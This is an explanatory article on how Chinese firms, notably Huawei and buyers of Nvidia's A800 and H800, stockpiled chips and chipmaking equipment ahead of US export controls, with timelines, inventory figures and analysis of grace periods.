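# How Chinese firms stockpile chips and chipmaking tools ahead of export controls

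## How an export control takes effect, and what can be bought first

In August 2020 Taiwan's exports reached a record $31.2 billion, partly because suppliers were rushing components to Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, before an American ban on sales to it took effect in mid-September. The rush pushed exports $1.5 billion to $2 billion above what Taiwan's finance authority had expected for the month, according to Bloomberg's *Taiwan Exports Surge to Record Amid Huawei Scramble for Chips* (2020).

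An export control forbids the sale of a listed item to a given country or company, or for a given use, or requires the seller to get a licence first. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the controls on chips. The buying window is the time between the first credible sign of a restriction and the day it applies. It often lasts months, and Chinese firms have used it to order items they were about to lose access to.

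American controls on Huawei date from 2019. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China as a whole, and it tightened those rules in October 2023 and December 2024. *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists three aims: to deny China advanced AI chips, to stop it from making substitutes, and to spare American industry by leaving trade in less advanced goods open. The last aim explains much of the stockpiling, because Chinese firms can still buy the next model down, which may not be legal a year later. BIS sometimes loosens controls too. In January 2026 its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced a presumption of denial for Nvidia's H200 chip with case-by-case review.

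### From wafer to accelerator

The main product at issue is the AI accelerator, a chip built for training and running AI models, such as Nvidia's H20 or Huawei's Ascend 910C. Nvidia and Huawei design these chips but leave the manufacturing to a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. TSMC in Taiwan is the largest foundry in the world and SMIC the largest in China.

The foundry starts with a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, and builds the circuit on it layer by layer. A deposition tool lays down a film, another machine coats the film with a light-sensitive resist, and a scanner projects the layer's pattern onto the resist. A developer washes away part of the resist, and an etching tool removes the film left bare. The cycle then repeats. In *The Lithography Loophole*, an American Enterprise Institute paper that argues for tighter controls, Fedasiuk and Torres (2026) count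 more than 80 of these printing steps for a modern 7-nanometre logic chip. At the end, the foundry cuts the wafer into dies, each a single piece of patterned silicon.

A processor die is of little use for AI without memory that can feed it data quickly, because it would spend most of its time idle. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory chips connected vertically through the silicon, is fast enough. A packaging plant places HBM stacks next to the processor die on a shared base to make an accelerator. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis, cited by CSIS, estimates that HBM accounts for roughly half the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia AI chip. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States dominate HBM production. A firm that stockpiles dies but has no HBM has no accelerators to sell, so Huawei has had to secure both.

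### How older scanners print 7-nanometre chips

Scanners are the hardest of the machines to replace, and the Dutch company ASML dominates the market. Its most advanced model, the EUV scanner, uses extreme ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. The Dutch government has never let one go to China, but China can buy the immersion DUV scanner, which uses deep ultraviolet light of 193 nanometres and shines it through a film of water to sharpen the image.

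Optics sets a limit on what one exposure can do. The narrowest line in a dense pattern is about

*k* × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture,

where the aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens gathers and *k* cannot fall below 0.25. For an immersion scanner, with an aperture of 1.35, that gives 0.25 × 193 ÷ 1.35, or about 36 nanometres. The densest wiring on a 7-nanometre chip needs lines of around 20 (the "7" is a trade name and no longer measures any feature). For an EUV scanner with an aperture of 0.33 the limit is about 10.

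Multi-patterning gets around the limit by printing one layer in several passes. In the simplest version, the scanner prints every second line, an etching tool cuts them, and the scanner prints the lines in between after a fresh coat of resist. In another version, a deposition tool coats the side walls of each printed line and an etching tool then removes the line itself, leaving two thin walls in its place. Both versions rely on deposition and etching tools as well as the scanner, which is one reason those tools are also on the control lists. CSIS notes that the December 2024 rules give obstructing multi-patterning as a purpose of many of the new equipment controls.

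The method works, but estimates from outside SMIC suggest that it takes more scanner time and produces fewer usable chips. SMIC was selling 7-nanometre chips in 2022 without any EUV machines. Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that a Chinese factory has to double or quadruple the passes on the dozen or so most critical layers, and so uses one and a half to two times as many scanner hours per wafer as TSMC. Each extra pass must also line up with the last one, and errors ruin dies. Industry insiders put the share of usable chips at about 40%, compared with the usual 80%, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. For SMIC's harder 5-nanometre process, Fedasiuk and Torres give yields as low as 20%.

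### Whom a control reaches

BIS can apply a control to a whole country or to particular customers. It restricts particular customers through the Entity List, the US list of foreign organisations to which controlled exports need a licence. Huawei has been on the list since 2019, SMIC since 2020 and the memory maker YMTC since 2022 (Tom's Hardware, *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*).

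Listing a company does not necessarily end sales to it. The House Select Committee on the CCP, a congressional panel on competition with China, found that BIS kept granting licences for equipment sales to SMIC after 2020. Other factories may also still be free to buy equipment that a listed one cannot. For example, American rules bar sales of many older immersion scanners only to certain Chinese companies, while the strictest limits, which cover the whole country, start at the performance of ASML's NXT:2000i. Industry sources told CSIS that SMIC, Huawei and others had used shell companies and partner firms to keep buying American equipment.

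Most of these chips and tools come from Taiwan, South Korea, Japan or the Netherlands, where American law does not ordinarily apply. The foreign direct product rule extends American law to goods made abroad with American technology or software. The 2020 version covered chips that a foreign foundry made to Huawei's designs if equipment essential to making them derived from specified American technology. TSMC's factories used such equipment, as do the Korean plants that make HBM.

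In December 2024 BIS extended the rule to chipmaking machines that contain a chip made with American tools. BIS presumes that any chip meets this description, according to its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The extended rule largely exempts exporters in 33 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan. The Dutch and Japanese governments therefore mostly determine how long Chinese factories can keep buying machines from those two countries.

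BIS can impose a control faster, without publishing a rule, by sending a specific company an is-informed letter, which tells it that certain exports need a licence immediately. The law firm Miller & Chevalier notes that BIS has used these letters increasingly in recent years, and thinks it probably sent the letter on AI chips for the sake of speed. BIS also used an is-informed letter to restrict Nvidia's H20 in April 2025. The public learned of that restriction from Nvidia's filings, as Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia, AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025) reported.

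### From first draft to last shipment

A control starts as a proposal that passes between government departments. The proposal binds nobody, so a buyer who hears of it can order whatever the seller will make, and buyers tend to hear. In November 2019, The Japan Times carried a report, citing two sources, that US officials wanted more power to stop foreign shipments to Huawei. Reuters' *U.S. mulls cutting Huawei off from global chip suppliers* described the draft rule in February 2020, three months before BIS issued it. TSMC had begun to raise output of Huawei's 5G chips in late 2019, according to TechCentral's *Huawei outhustles Trump by stockpiling 5G chips* (2020).

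Talks with allies can add far more time. In January 2023 the United States, Japan and the Netherlands reportedly agreed to restrict some chipmaking machines, and each government then had to write its own rules. Fedasiuk and Torres say that Dutch controls did not cover advanced immersion scanners until September 2024, which gave Chinese firms two years to stockpile. Hindustan Times dates the Dutch curbs on top-end DUV machines to 2023, but the two dates appear to refer to different machines. The newest immersion scanners came under Dutch licensing in 2023. The older NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i moved from American to Dutch licensing in September 2024. *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, from the opinion newsletter Amuse on X, cites ASML's own disclosures for that change. Chinese firms therefore had a different amount of time to buy each model, rather than a single two-year window.

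American procedure doesn't require this much warning. Most federal agencies must publish a draft regulation and invite comments before making it final, but export controls are exempt, and the Huawei rule invokes that exemption (Federal Register, 2020). BIS could in principle impose a control without notice. Firms get their warning from leaks and diplomacy or, when Congress legislates, from the text of the bill.

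An export control binds sellers from its effective date, which can be the day it is announced or later. The Huawei rule took effect on 15 May 2020, the day BIS announced it, and TSMC accepted no new Huawei orders from then on (Frumusanu, 2020, *TSMC Confirms Halt to Huawei Shipments In September*). BIS announced its 2023 chip rules on 17 October, according to the legal news site Mondaq, and they took effect on 17 November, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. During such a gap, a buyer can still take whatever the seller has in stock or can finish in time, which helps with chips but hardly at all with a machine that takes many months to build.

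Even after a rule takes effect, some goods may still be shipped. The December 2024 rule took effect on 2 December, but sellers of HBM and of many machines had until 31 December to comply. Goods already on their way on 6 January 2025 could still arrive until 3 February, except at 16 organisations under the strictest kind of listing, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's slides *Revisions/Additions to: Advanced Computing & SME Rule* (2024). The Huawei rule was more generous, allowing chips that had entered production before 15 May 2020 to ship until 14 September. A customer could not add to its orders in those four months, but it could press the foundry to finish them, and the effect is visible in Taiwan's August exports.

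After that, Chinese firms have only the goods already inside China and whatever licences the government has granted or continues to grant. Under the 2024 rule, if an exporter has delivered a tool to a Chinese warehouse, moving it later to the factory that was always its intended user does not count as a new transfer. A chipmaker can therefore buy a machine for an unfinished building and install it after the rule has come into force.

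### Chips, components and machines

The value of an early purchase depends on what the firm buys. Finished accelerators work on arrival and need little from the seller afterwards. But they lose value quickly, even while sitting unused in a warehouse, because rivals outside China move to better chips every year or two. It therefore usually makes sense to install them at once.

HBM and processor dies are components that a firm can store and draw down month by month, with each one used up when it goes into an accelerator. Older generations will do. *Chinese firms stockpile high-end Samsung chips as they await new US curbs* (Yang, Potkin and Freifeld, 2024) reported that Chinese demand in 2024 centred on HBM2E, two generations behind the best available.

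Unlike a chip or a memory stack, a chipmaking machine keeps producing for years. By Fedasiuk and Torres's figures, a common immersion scanner can make at most about 2.4 million passes over a wafer in a year. If a 7-nanometre wafer takes roughly 100 passes, one scanner doing all of them without stopping would print some 24,000 wafers a year. Real factories get less because machines stop. Machines also need upkeep, so a government that cannot take a scanner back can still cut off its spare parts. Scanners need specialised maintenance about every six months, and ASML often does that work itself. American toolmakers are no longer allowed to service equipment in China's advanced factories, but ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron still are, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*.

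The installed base is all the machines already delivered to factories, most of them in use. A reserve is what a firm has bought beyond its present needs and holds for later. A scanner that prints wafers every day is part of the installed base, not a reserve, but it still weakens the effect of an export control because the factory keeps producing after new sales end. A reserve of components is measured by coverage time, which is how long it meets the firm's needs once supply stops.

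### Why a surge in imports is not proof

Trade statistics record what crossed a border and when, but not why. Taiwan's finance authority named four causes of the jump in exports in August 2020: the Huawei deadline, demand for equipment to work and study at home during the pandemic, the usual pick-up in the second half of the year, and steadier material prices. It estimated that Huawei added $1.5 billion to $2 billion to exports, relative to its own forecast. Exports rose about $2.4 billion year on year, so Huawei appears to account for most of the rise, though measuring its effect against August 2019 could give a different figure.

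Stockpiling is harder to identify with machines than with chips. A scanner delivered this spring may have been ordered a year or more ago. China has also been building factories with public money, including at least $48 billion in the latest round of the state's main chip fund, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP. New factories need tools whether or not a ban is coming, and many make ordinary chips. China produces about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, according to Hindustan Times, and the same DUV scanners print those.

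Better evidence of a reserve would be machines still in their crates, inventories that grow faster than sales, or orders well beyond what a firm's factories could use. Such evidence is patchy. Yang and colleagues relied on unnamed sources for their report that Chinese companies were hoarding HBM, and they gave no volume or value for the hoard. Their report does show that buying can start months before news of a restriction, since Chinese firms had stepped up their HBM purchases early in 2024 and the press reported in late July that a restriction was coming.

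The first column of dates below therefore shows when the public could know about each measure, though some buyers probably knew sooner. The last row covers the MATCH Act, a bill that would force a near-total ban on immersion DUV sales to China and end the servicing of machines in leading Chinese factories. The date of its introduction comes from IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that the last lawmaker whose consent it needed agreed on 3 December 2026 to attach it to the annual defence bill.

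| Item | First public sign | Announcement | Effective date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's chips from TSMC | November 2019 | 15 May 2020 | 15 May 2020; chips already in production could ship until 14 September |
| Nvidia A800 and H800 | June 2023 | 17 October 2023 | 17 November 2023, as published |
| ASML immersion DUV scanners | January 2023 | June 2023; September 2024 for the NXT:1970i and 1980i | September 2023; September 2024 |
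| Other chipmaking equipment (US rules) | January 2023; late July 2024 | 17 October 2023; 2 December 2024 | 17 November 2023; 2 December 2024, with compliance for many tools by 31 December |
| HBM | Late July 2024 | 2 December 2024 | 2 December 2024, with compliance by 31 December |
| Nvidia H20 | January 2025 | April 2025, by letter | At once |
| Scanners and servicing under the MATCH Act | 2 April 2026 | Not yet law in early December 2026 | For allied firms, 150 days or more after enactment |

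## Huawei's last chips from TSMC, 2019 to 2020

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) left Huawei no time to stock up on American goods when it put the company on the Entity List in May 2019. The bureau's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) covered Huawei and 68 affiliates, took effect on 16 May, and exempted only shipments already on their way to a port. According to the National Law Review (2019), BIS meant the listing to apply from 4:15 that afternoon, several days before formal publication, perhaps because it feared sellers would otherwise rush to fill orders.

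But the chips Huawei needed most came from Taiwan, and the listing largely did not cover them. It applied to American products, and to foreign products that contained enough controlled American parts or were made directly from certain kinds of American technology. Processors that Huawei designed and TSMC made generally met neither test, even though TSMC used American machines. Huawei kept ordering from foreign foundries, and the Commerce Department later gave this as its reason for changing the rules, according to EMSNow's *BIS Amends Direct Product Rule To Target Huawei*. The press first reported plans to close the gap in November 2019, when Huawei had already had six months to anticipate the change.

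### The last orders

BIS closed the gap on 15 May 2020 with the foreign direct product rule, but gave TSMC until 14 September to deliver chips already in production. People usually call this a 120-day allowance, although the dates in the Federal Register's *Export Administration Regulations* (2020) are 122 days apart.

The allowance gave TSMC only about enough time to finish the wafers it had started, because a wafer for an advanced chip spends roughly three months in the factory. One commenter asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to move the deadline to 15 November to fit a more realistic production cycle. BIS refused in *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020), saying that it had worked out the length with many producers and that no other producer had asked for more time. The size of the last delivery therefore depended mainly on how many wafers TSMC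 had begun by 15 May. TSMC's decision to raise output of Huawei's 5G chips in late 2019 probably mattered more than anything Huawei could do over the summer.

The May rule applied only to chips Huawei had designed, so that summer the company could still buy processors designed by others, even if TSMC made them on the same production lines. Some of the components that drove Taiwan's exports to a record in August may have been such processors.

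That option lasted three months. From 17 August BIS applied the rule to chips of any design if Huawei was a party to the sale or if the chips were going into a Huawei product. Foundries could deliver chips already in production on that date until 14 September, which gave sellers of standard chips four weeks, compared with the four months TSMC had had. BIS also clarified that the rule covered unfinished wafers, so a foundry could not ship half-made chips for another company to complete. It rejected an industry association's request to exempt older kinds of chip, such as those made on 28-nanometre and coarser processes.

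BIS would normally refuse a licence, but it would consider applications case by case for chips that could support only equipment below the 5G level, so Huawei could hope to keep buying chips for 4G phones.

### What Huawei had in stock

Huawei's audited accounts show a large build-up of stock in 2019. Its *Annual Report 2019* puts inventories, together with a small amount of contract costs, at CNY 167.4 billion (about $24 billion) at the end of the year. That was 73% more than a year earlier, while revenue grew by only 19%. Huawei took 111 days to turn over its stock, up from 77. At the earlier pace it would have needed about CNY 116 billion of stock, so about CNY 51 billion ($7 billion) was beyond its usual needs.

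This is only a rough measure of the reserve, and it overstates Huawei's chip stock because it includes finished phones and network equipment. Some of those products may have been hard to sell, since Huawei acknowledged that the listing had affected sales of certain products. Suppliers financed much of the build-up, as the amount Huawei owed them rose by CNY 41 billion that year.

The inventory breakdown in Huawei's *Annual Report 2020* suggests that the company kept stockpiling that year, even though its total inventories hardly changed.

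| CNY billion | End of 2019 | End of 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw materials | 58.5 | 89.2 |
| Manufacturing work in progress | 27.1 | 24.9 |
| Finished goods | 52.2 | 34.4 |
| Dispatched goods and contract work in progress | 20.5 | 12.5 |
| Other inventories | 7.0 | 6.3 |
| Total | 165.4 | 167.3 |

Huawei reduced its stock of finished products and increased its stock of parts and materials by CNY 31 billion, or 52%. Its accounts show stocks on 31 December, three and a half months after TSMC's deliveries ended. Huawei had presumably used some of the chips by then, so its chip stock may have been larger in September.

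Not all of this stock was useful, however. Raw materials include screens, cameras and memory as well as processors, and a phone maker that runs out of processors has little use for the screens it bought to go with them. A rise in raw materials can therefore reflect a shortage of one component as well as a reserve of another. Huawei wrote down its inventories by CNY 11.3 billion in 2020, three times as much as in 2019. It said this included parts and half-built goods that it might be unable to use in production because of "the Events", apparently its term for the American restrictions. It also wrote down idle machinery and other equipment, mainly for the same reason.

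Huawei's rotating chairman Ken Hu said at the presentation of the company's 2020 results that "we have sufficiently stockpiled semiconductor chips for two years", according to the English version of a Korean report by Cha, in *Event on the 31st*. This could mean either that Huawei had enough chips for the next two years or that it had spent the past two years buying them.

Huawei's accounts rule out a two-year supply for the company as a whole. Huawei spent CNY 460 billion on the goods it sold in 2020, so CNY 89 billion of raw materials would have lasted about ten weeks at that rate. They would have lasted somewhat longer in practice, because the cost of finished goods also includes assembly. Huawei could still have held two years' supply of a particular chip if it needed that chip in small numbers.

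Base stations are the radio equipment that connects phones to a mobile network. According to the TechCentral report on Huawei's 5G chips, which relied on unnamed sources, TSMC delivered more than two million of Huawei's main base-station chip, enough to keep Chinese phone networks supplied through at least 2021. Even if each chip had cost $500, two million would have cost $1 billion, about 7% of the value of Huawei's raw materials at the end of 2020.

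Phone processors would have been harder to stockpile. Huawei shipped more than 240 million phones in 2019. At an assumed $30 each, one year's processors would have cost over $7 billion, more than half the value of all the raw materials Huawei held, and TSMC would have had to make them on top of its normal deliveries. Guo Ping, another of Huawei's rotating chairmen, told reporters in September 2020 that the company had enough chips for base stations and other business equipment but was still looking for a solution for phones, which used hundreds of millions of chips a year.

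### Which products lasted

The phone business began to shrink within weeks. In October 2020 Huawei launched the Mate 40, whose most advanced versions used a new 5-nanometre processor from TSMC. Huawei had no successor to that chip. In November it agreed to sell Honor, its cheaper phone brand, which by Huawei's account shipped about 70 million phones a year. Huawei attributed the sale to a persistent lack of components for its phone business. Fortune (2021) reported that Huawei's revenue for the last quarter of 2020 was lower than a year earlier, the company's first such fall on record.

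Huawei's revenue for 2020 as a whole still rose by 3.8%, so someone looking only at the annual figure could have concluded that the restrictions were not working. But Neil Shah of the research firm Counterpoint told Fortune in March 2021 that the damage to the phone business could wipe out some $30 billion of revenue that year.

Huawei's total revenue fell from CNY 891.4 billion in 2020 to CNY 636.8 billion in 2021, according to its *Annual Report 2021*. Nearly all of the decline came from the consumer business, which consists mostly of phones. Its revenue fell by about half, from CNY 482.9 billion to CNY 243.4 billion, a drop of roughly $37 billion. Revenue from telecommunications operators, which buy base stations, fell by only 7%.

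Market research firms estimate that Huawei's phone shipments fell from about 190 million in 2020 to around 35 million in 2021, partly because it sold Honor, whose phones are not in the 2021 figure. Excluding Honor's 70 million phones from the 2019 total as well, shipments still fell from some 170 million to 35 million, or by about four-fifths in two years. This comparison understates the damage, because the shortage also caused the sale of Honor.

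The revenue from operators is what one would expect if the reserve of base-station chips had lasted, but it is weaker evidence than it seems because it includes software and services that need no new chips. Base stations stay on sale for years with the same processor, and an operator halfway through building a network has good reason to stay with its supplier. Phone buyers expect a faster chip every year, so phone processors lose value in storage, as AI accelerators do.

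Some of Huawei's remaining phones used chips from Qualcomm, the American chip designer, instead of the stock. Qualcomm obtained a licence in November 2020 to sell Huawei 4G chips, and Huawei used them in its main models in 2021 and 2022. These phones could not connect to 5G networks, while most rival models at the same price could. It is hard to say exactly when the TSMC processors ran out, because Huawei sold some models with either a Qualcomm chip or one from the stock.

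### The Mate 60 and the value of the time gained

In August 2023, almost three years after TSMC's last delivery, Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with 5G speeds and a 7-nanometre processor that SMIC had made in China.

Some people credit the stockpile with getting Huawei that far, because it kept the company going until SMIC was ready. This view has some merit. Huawei did not have to withdraw from the Chinese 5G network business in 2021, which would have forced its customers to turn to competitors, and they might not have come back. It also increased its research spending by almost 8% in 2020, to CNY 141.9 billion, instead of cutting back to save money. Huawei's chip designers had to adapt their work to SMIC's process, and they could do that only if the company kept paying them.

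Huawei probably did not need the stockpile to keep paying its chip designers. At the end of 2020 it had CNY 357 billion in cash and short-term investments, enough for about two and a half years of research at that year's rate, so it could have supported them for a long time on much lower sales. The stockpile also did little to sustain Huawei's phone business until the Mate 60 arrived with a Chinese-made chip. Phone revenue had halved by 2021, and for most of the time before the Mate 60, Huawei was selling far fewer phones, many of them with American 4G processors.

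The stockpile also played no part in manufacturing the new processor, which SMIC made with scanners and other tools bought from abroad. Without those tools, a larger stockpile of TSMC chips would have lasted longer but still run out. SMIC was already selling 7-nanometre chips to another customer in 2022, so it would probably have reached 7 nanometres even if Huawei had not stockpiled chips in 2020, although a weaker Huawei might have been a smaller customer. Huawei's switch to Chinese suppliers was incomplete even after 2020, because TSMC made some of the dies that ended up in Huawei's AI chips.

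Stockpiling protected Huawei's base stations, which needed few chips and changed slowly, but it could not save its phones, which needed hundreds of millions of chips and a new design every year. For base stations, the year between the listing and the May 2020 rule probably mattered more than the 122 days that followed, because TSMC had been making the extra chips since late 2019. If BIS had applied the wider rule when it listed Huawei, the company might have had no such reserve. If BIS had instead issued the May 2020 rule without the allowance, Huawei would probably have lost most of its Mate 40 phones and kept many of its base-station chips.

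## Nvidia's A800 and H800 before the October 2023 rule

The US government first restricted AI accelerators on 26 August 2022, when it told Nvidia that it needed a licence, effective immediately, to export the A100 or the forthcoming H100 to China, including Hong Kong. The A100 was then the usual chip for training large AI models. Nvidia's Chinese customers got no grace period, whereas TSMC had four months to finish Huawei's last chips. Nvidia disclosed the order in a 31 August filing, quoted in WorldECR's *New licence requirement may force NVIDIA to ‘transition’ operations out of China*, and said it put about $400 million of potential sales to China at risk. The order was an is-informed letter, which BIS rarely used at the time, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2022).

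A day later Nvidia disclosed temporary permissions in a filing that PC Gamer's *US orders Nvidia to halt sale of $400M worth of GPUs* reprints. Nvidia could continue the exports it needed to develop the H100. It could support American customers of the A100 until 1 March 2023, and it could handle orders for both chips through its Hong Kong facility until 1 September 2023. Nvidia still needed a licence to sell either chip to a customer in China, so the Hong Kong permission did not give Chinese buyers an extra year.

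The letter's definition of the restricted chips gave Chinese buyers a more useful opening. It covered future Nvidia chips only if they roughly matched the A100 in both peak performance and the speed at which chips exchange data, according to the filing in Shacknews' *NVIDIA (NVDA) exports to China have new U.S. government-imposed license requirements*. A chip that calculated as fast as the A100 but exchanged data more slowly would need no licence. BIS kept this two-part test in the rule it issued that October.

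### Building chips below the limit

Developers train a large AI model on hundreds or thousands of accelerators, which constantly exchange intermediate results. If the connections between them are slow, the chips sit idle part of the time. The October 2022 rule set the limit for data exchange at 600 gigabytes per second, counting traffic in both directions, according to Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer related Export Controls*.

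The A100's connection to other chips ran at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia cut that to 400 and began selling the slower version as the A800 in November 2022. The connection speed was the only difference between the two chips, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Prepares H800 Adaptation of H100 GPU for the Chinese Market* (2023). Nvidia could not rely on a software cap that customers might reverse, because the limit also applied to chips that were "programmable to have" the higher rate, as ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) notes.

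Nvidia did the same with the H100 in early 2023, producing the H800. Press reports at the time put the H800's chip-to-chip transfer speed at about 300 gigabytes per second. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek, which runs H800s, gives 400 in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), compared with 900 for the H100. Nvidia also slowed the H800's 64-bit arithmetic, which matters for scientific simulation but very little for AI, where most calculations use fewer bits.

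In the quarter that ended in October 2022, Nvidia made up for most of the lost A100 and H100 revenue by selling alternative products to China, according to its *CFO Commentary on Third Quarter Fiscal 2023 Results*. Chinese firms had no time to stockpile the A100, but they did not need to, because within about ten weeks they could buy the A800, which was almost the same chip.

### Orders worth $5 billion

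By the summer of 2023 Chinese internet companies had two reasons to buy as many of these chips as they could. ChatGPT had started a race to build large language models, and in June the press reported that Washington might restrict the A800 as well. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had already ordered about $1 billion of Nvidia chips that year, as much as the whole Chinese market had ordered in 2022, according to Chinese media cited in *China's ByteDance Has Gobbled Up $1 Billion of Nvidia GPUs for AI* (Tom's Hardware, 2023).

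In August the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered chips worth $5 billion. About $1 billion was for some 100,000 A800s due in 2023, and $4 billion was for chips due in 2024, according to the summary by Qian (2023) in *Web Giants Spend Big Each Year, Nvidia Says*. Data Center Dynamics reported that ByteDance's share included almost 70,000 A800s for 2024, worth about $700 million. Both sets of A800s work out at about $10,000 per chip. The $4 billion would buy 400,000 A800s at that price, or about 114,000 H800s at $35,000 each, the price in China that TechPowerUp (2023) gave in July.

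The Financial Times linked the orders to fear of new restrictions. Nvidia replied that internet and cloud companies spend billions of dollars a year on data-centre equipment and often order many months ahead. Nvidia had an interest in playing down talk of stockpiling, which could encourage Washington to act faster, but its financial accounts give its explanation some support.

Nvidia's data-centre revenue was about $47.5 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2024, and 14% of it, or $6.7 billion, came from China, according to Nvidia (2024). China's share was only a "mid-single digit percentage" in the last quarter of that year, almost all of which came after the new controls. If that share was 5%, revenue from China was about $0.9 billion in that quarter and roughly $5.7 billion in the nine months to the end of October 2023, or about a fifth of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in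 those nine months. In the previous financial year, China's share was 19%, or $2.9 billion.

Chinese spending over the nine months was therefore roughly double the earlier twelve-month total, but spending elsewhere had grown about as much, so China's share hardly changed. Customers everywhere wanted more chips than Nvidia could make, and if Chinese firms were trying to buy ahead of a ban, they don't seem to have got more than their usual share. The $4 billion ordered for 2024 was also less than China had just spent in nine months, although the comparison is rough because Nvidia's figure covers all its Chinese customers and includes networking equipment. An order of that size could have met four large companies' ordinary needs for a year, with little left over.

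A Baidu employee told the Financial Times that the company could not train any large language model without Nvidia's chips, which also suggests that Baidu needed the chips for current work more than for a reserve. This evidence doesn't rule out stockpiling, because a company can place an ordinary-sized order earlier than it otherwise would without changing the annual totals.

Ordering early also seemed safer than it was. Experts cited by Qian said that new export controls generally did not affect confirmed orders, so a buyer who believed them could treat a signed order for 2024 as almost as secure as chips already in stock.

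### Six days in October

BIS announced the new rule on 17 October 2023. It dropped the test for data exchange, so the feature that had kept the A800 and H800 legal no longer helped. The main test was now "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The A800 can perform 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores 4,992 (312 × 16), just above the limit of 4,800. The H800 scores about three times as high. Nvidia (2023) told investors the same day that the rule covered both chips, along with the A100, the H100, the L40 and L40S data-centre chips and the RTX 4090, a gaming card.

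The rule was to take effect on 17 November. Some companies had asked for more time to study such rules. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) agreed that more time would help them comply, but said that a six-month delay to the October 2022 rule would have let Chinese buyers acquire important chipmaking equipment and stockpile parts for supercomputers. BIS delayed most of the new provisions by about 30 days, and did the same in a separate rule on chipmaking equipment.

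Nvidia had already delivered its 2023 orders to China and planned to use those 30 days to deliver some of its 2024 orders early, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Gao (2023) in *Nvidia may lose $5 billion China orders*. It had stopped taking new Chinese orders for its advanced chips. By then, major Chinese companies had placed orders worth more than $5 billion for 2024. The $5 billion in the Financial Times report, by contrast, included $1 billion of chips for 2023. Either the companies had ordered more since August or the two newspapers counted different buyers.

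On Monday 23 October, the US government told Nvidia that the licence requirement applied immediately to data-centre chips at or above the 4,800 limit. Nvidia disclosed this the next day, and Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023) listed the A100, A800, H100, H800 and L40S among the products affected. Silicon UK's *Nvidia Shares Sink On Report Of $5bn China AI Chip Cancellations* reported that Chinese firms had ordered the L40S in case Washington banned the A800 and H800. They therefore lost their fallback on the same day as the chips it was meant to replace. The RTX 4090 was not on the list and presumably stayed legal until November, because Nvidia sold it for gaming.

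Reuters (2023) reported that Nvidia did not say why the government had brought the date forward and that the Commerce Department declined to comment. The plan to rush deliveries is an obvious possible reason, but there is no public evidence that officials were responding to it.

Chinese buyers ended up with six days after the announcement instead of 31. Nvidia's sales give an idea of what the lost 25 days were worth. Its data-centre revenue was $14.51 billion in the quarter that ended on 29 October, or about $159 million a day, and Qian puts China's usual share at 20% to 25%.

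| | Six days, to 23 October | 31 days, to 17 November |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's data-centre sales worldwide | $0.96 billion | $4.9 billion |
| China's usual share | $0.19–0.24 billion | $1.0–1.2 billion |
| Portion of a $5 billion order | 4–5% | 20–25% |

At the normal pace, Nvidia could have delivered about a twentieth of the 2024 orders before the notice, and between a fifth and a quarter if BIS had kept to the published date. Actual deliveries in those six days may have been smaller, or larger if Nvidia had finished chips in stock or took some from other customers. But even if Nvidia had sent China every data-centre product it sold worldwide in those six days, it would have covered less than a fifth of the orders.

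Nvidia could not have made many extra chips even in the full 31 days. SemiAnalysis estimated that an H100 takes four to five months from the start of production to shipment on a finished circuit board. A chip ready to ship in early November would have entered production in June or July, months before the announcement.

### What happened to the 2024 orders

Nvidia did not deliver the chips that Chinese firms had ordered for 2024. It needed licences to do so, and it reported in early 2024 that it had received none for its restricted products. It had begun to ship small volumes of alternatives that complied with the new rule, the best known of which was the H20. TrendForce (2023), a market research firm, projected in November 2023 that ByteDance, Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent would together account for about 6.3% of the world's shipments of high-end AI servers in 2023, and that their share could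 fall below 4% in 2024.

The cancelled orders did Nvidia little harm at first, because other customers were waiting. Its data-centre revenue rose by 27% in the next quarter, according to Nvidia's *Q4FY24 CFO Commentary*, although sales to China had collapsed. Demand from other customers also meant that Nvidia had no unsold H800s that it needed to sell in China.

Adding up reported orders would greatly overstate how much Chinese firms had stockpiled. Of the $5 billion in orders reported by the Financial Times, probably only the $1 billion of A800s due in 2023 had arrived in full, because Nvidia had completed that year's deliveries before the rule came out.

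### The chips that arrived

Chinese customers obtained about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s in the year or so that the two chips could legally be sold to China, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which uses data from the research group Epoch AI. Measured by arithmetic speed, these chips were equivalent to about 155,000 H100s. The A800s accounted for about 38,000 of that total, and the H800s for the remaining three-quarters.

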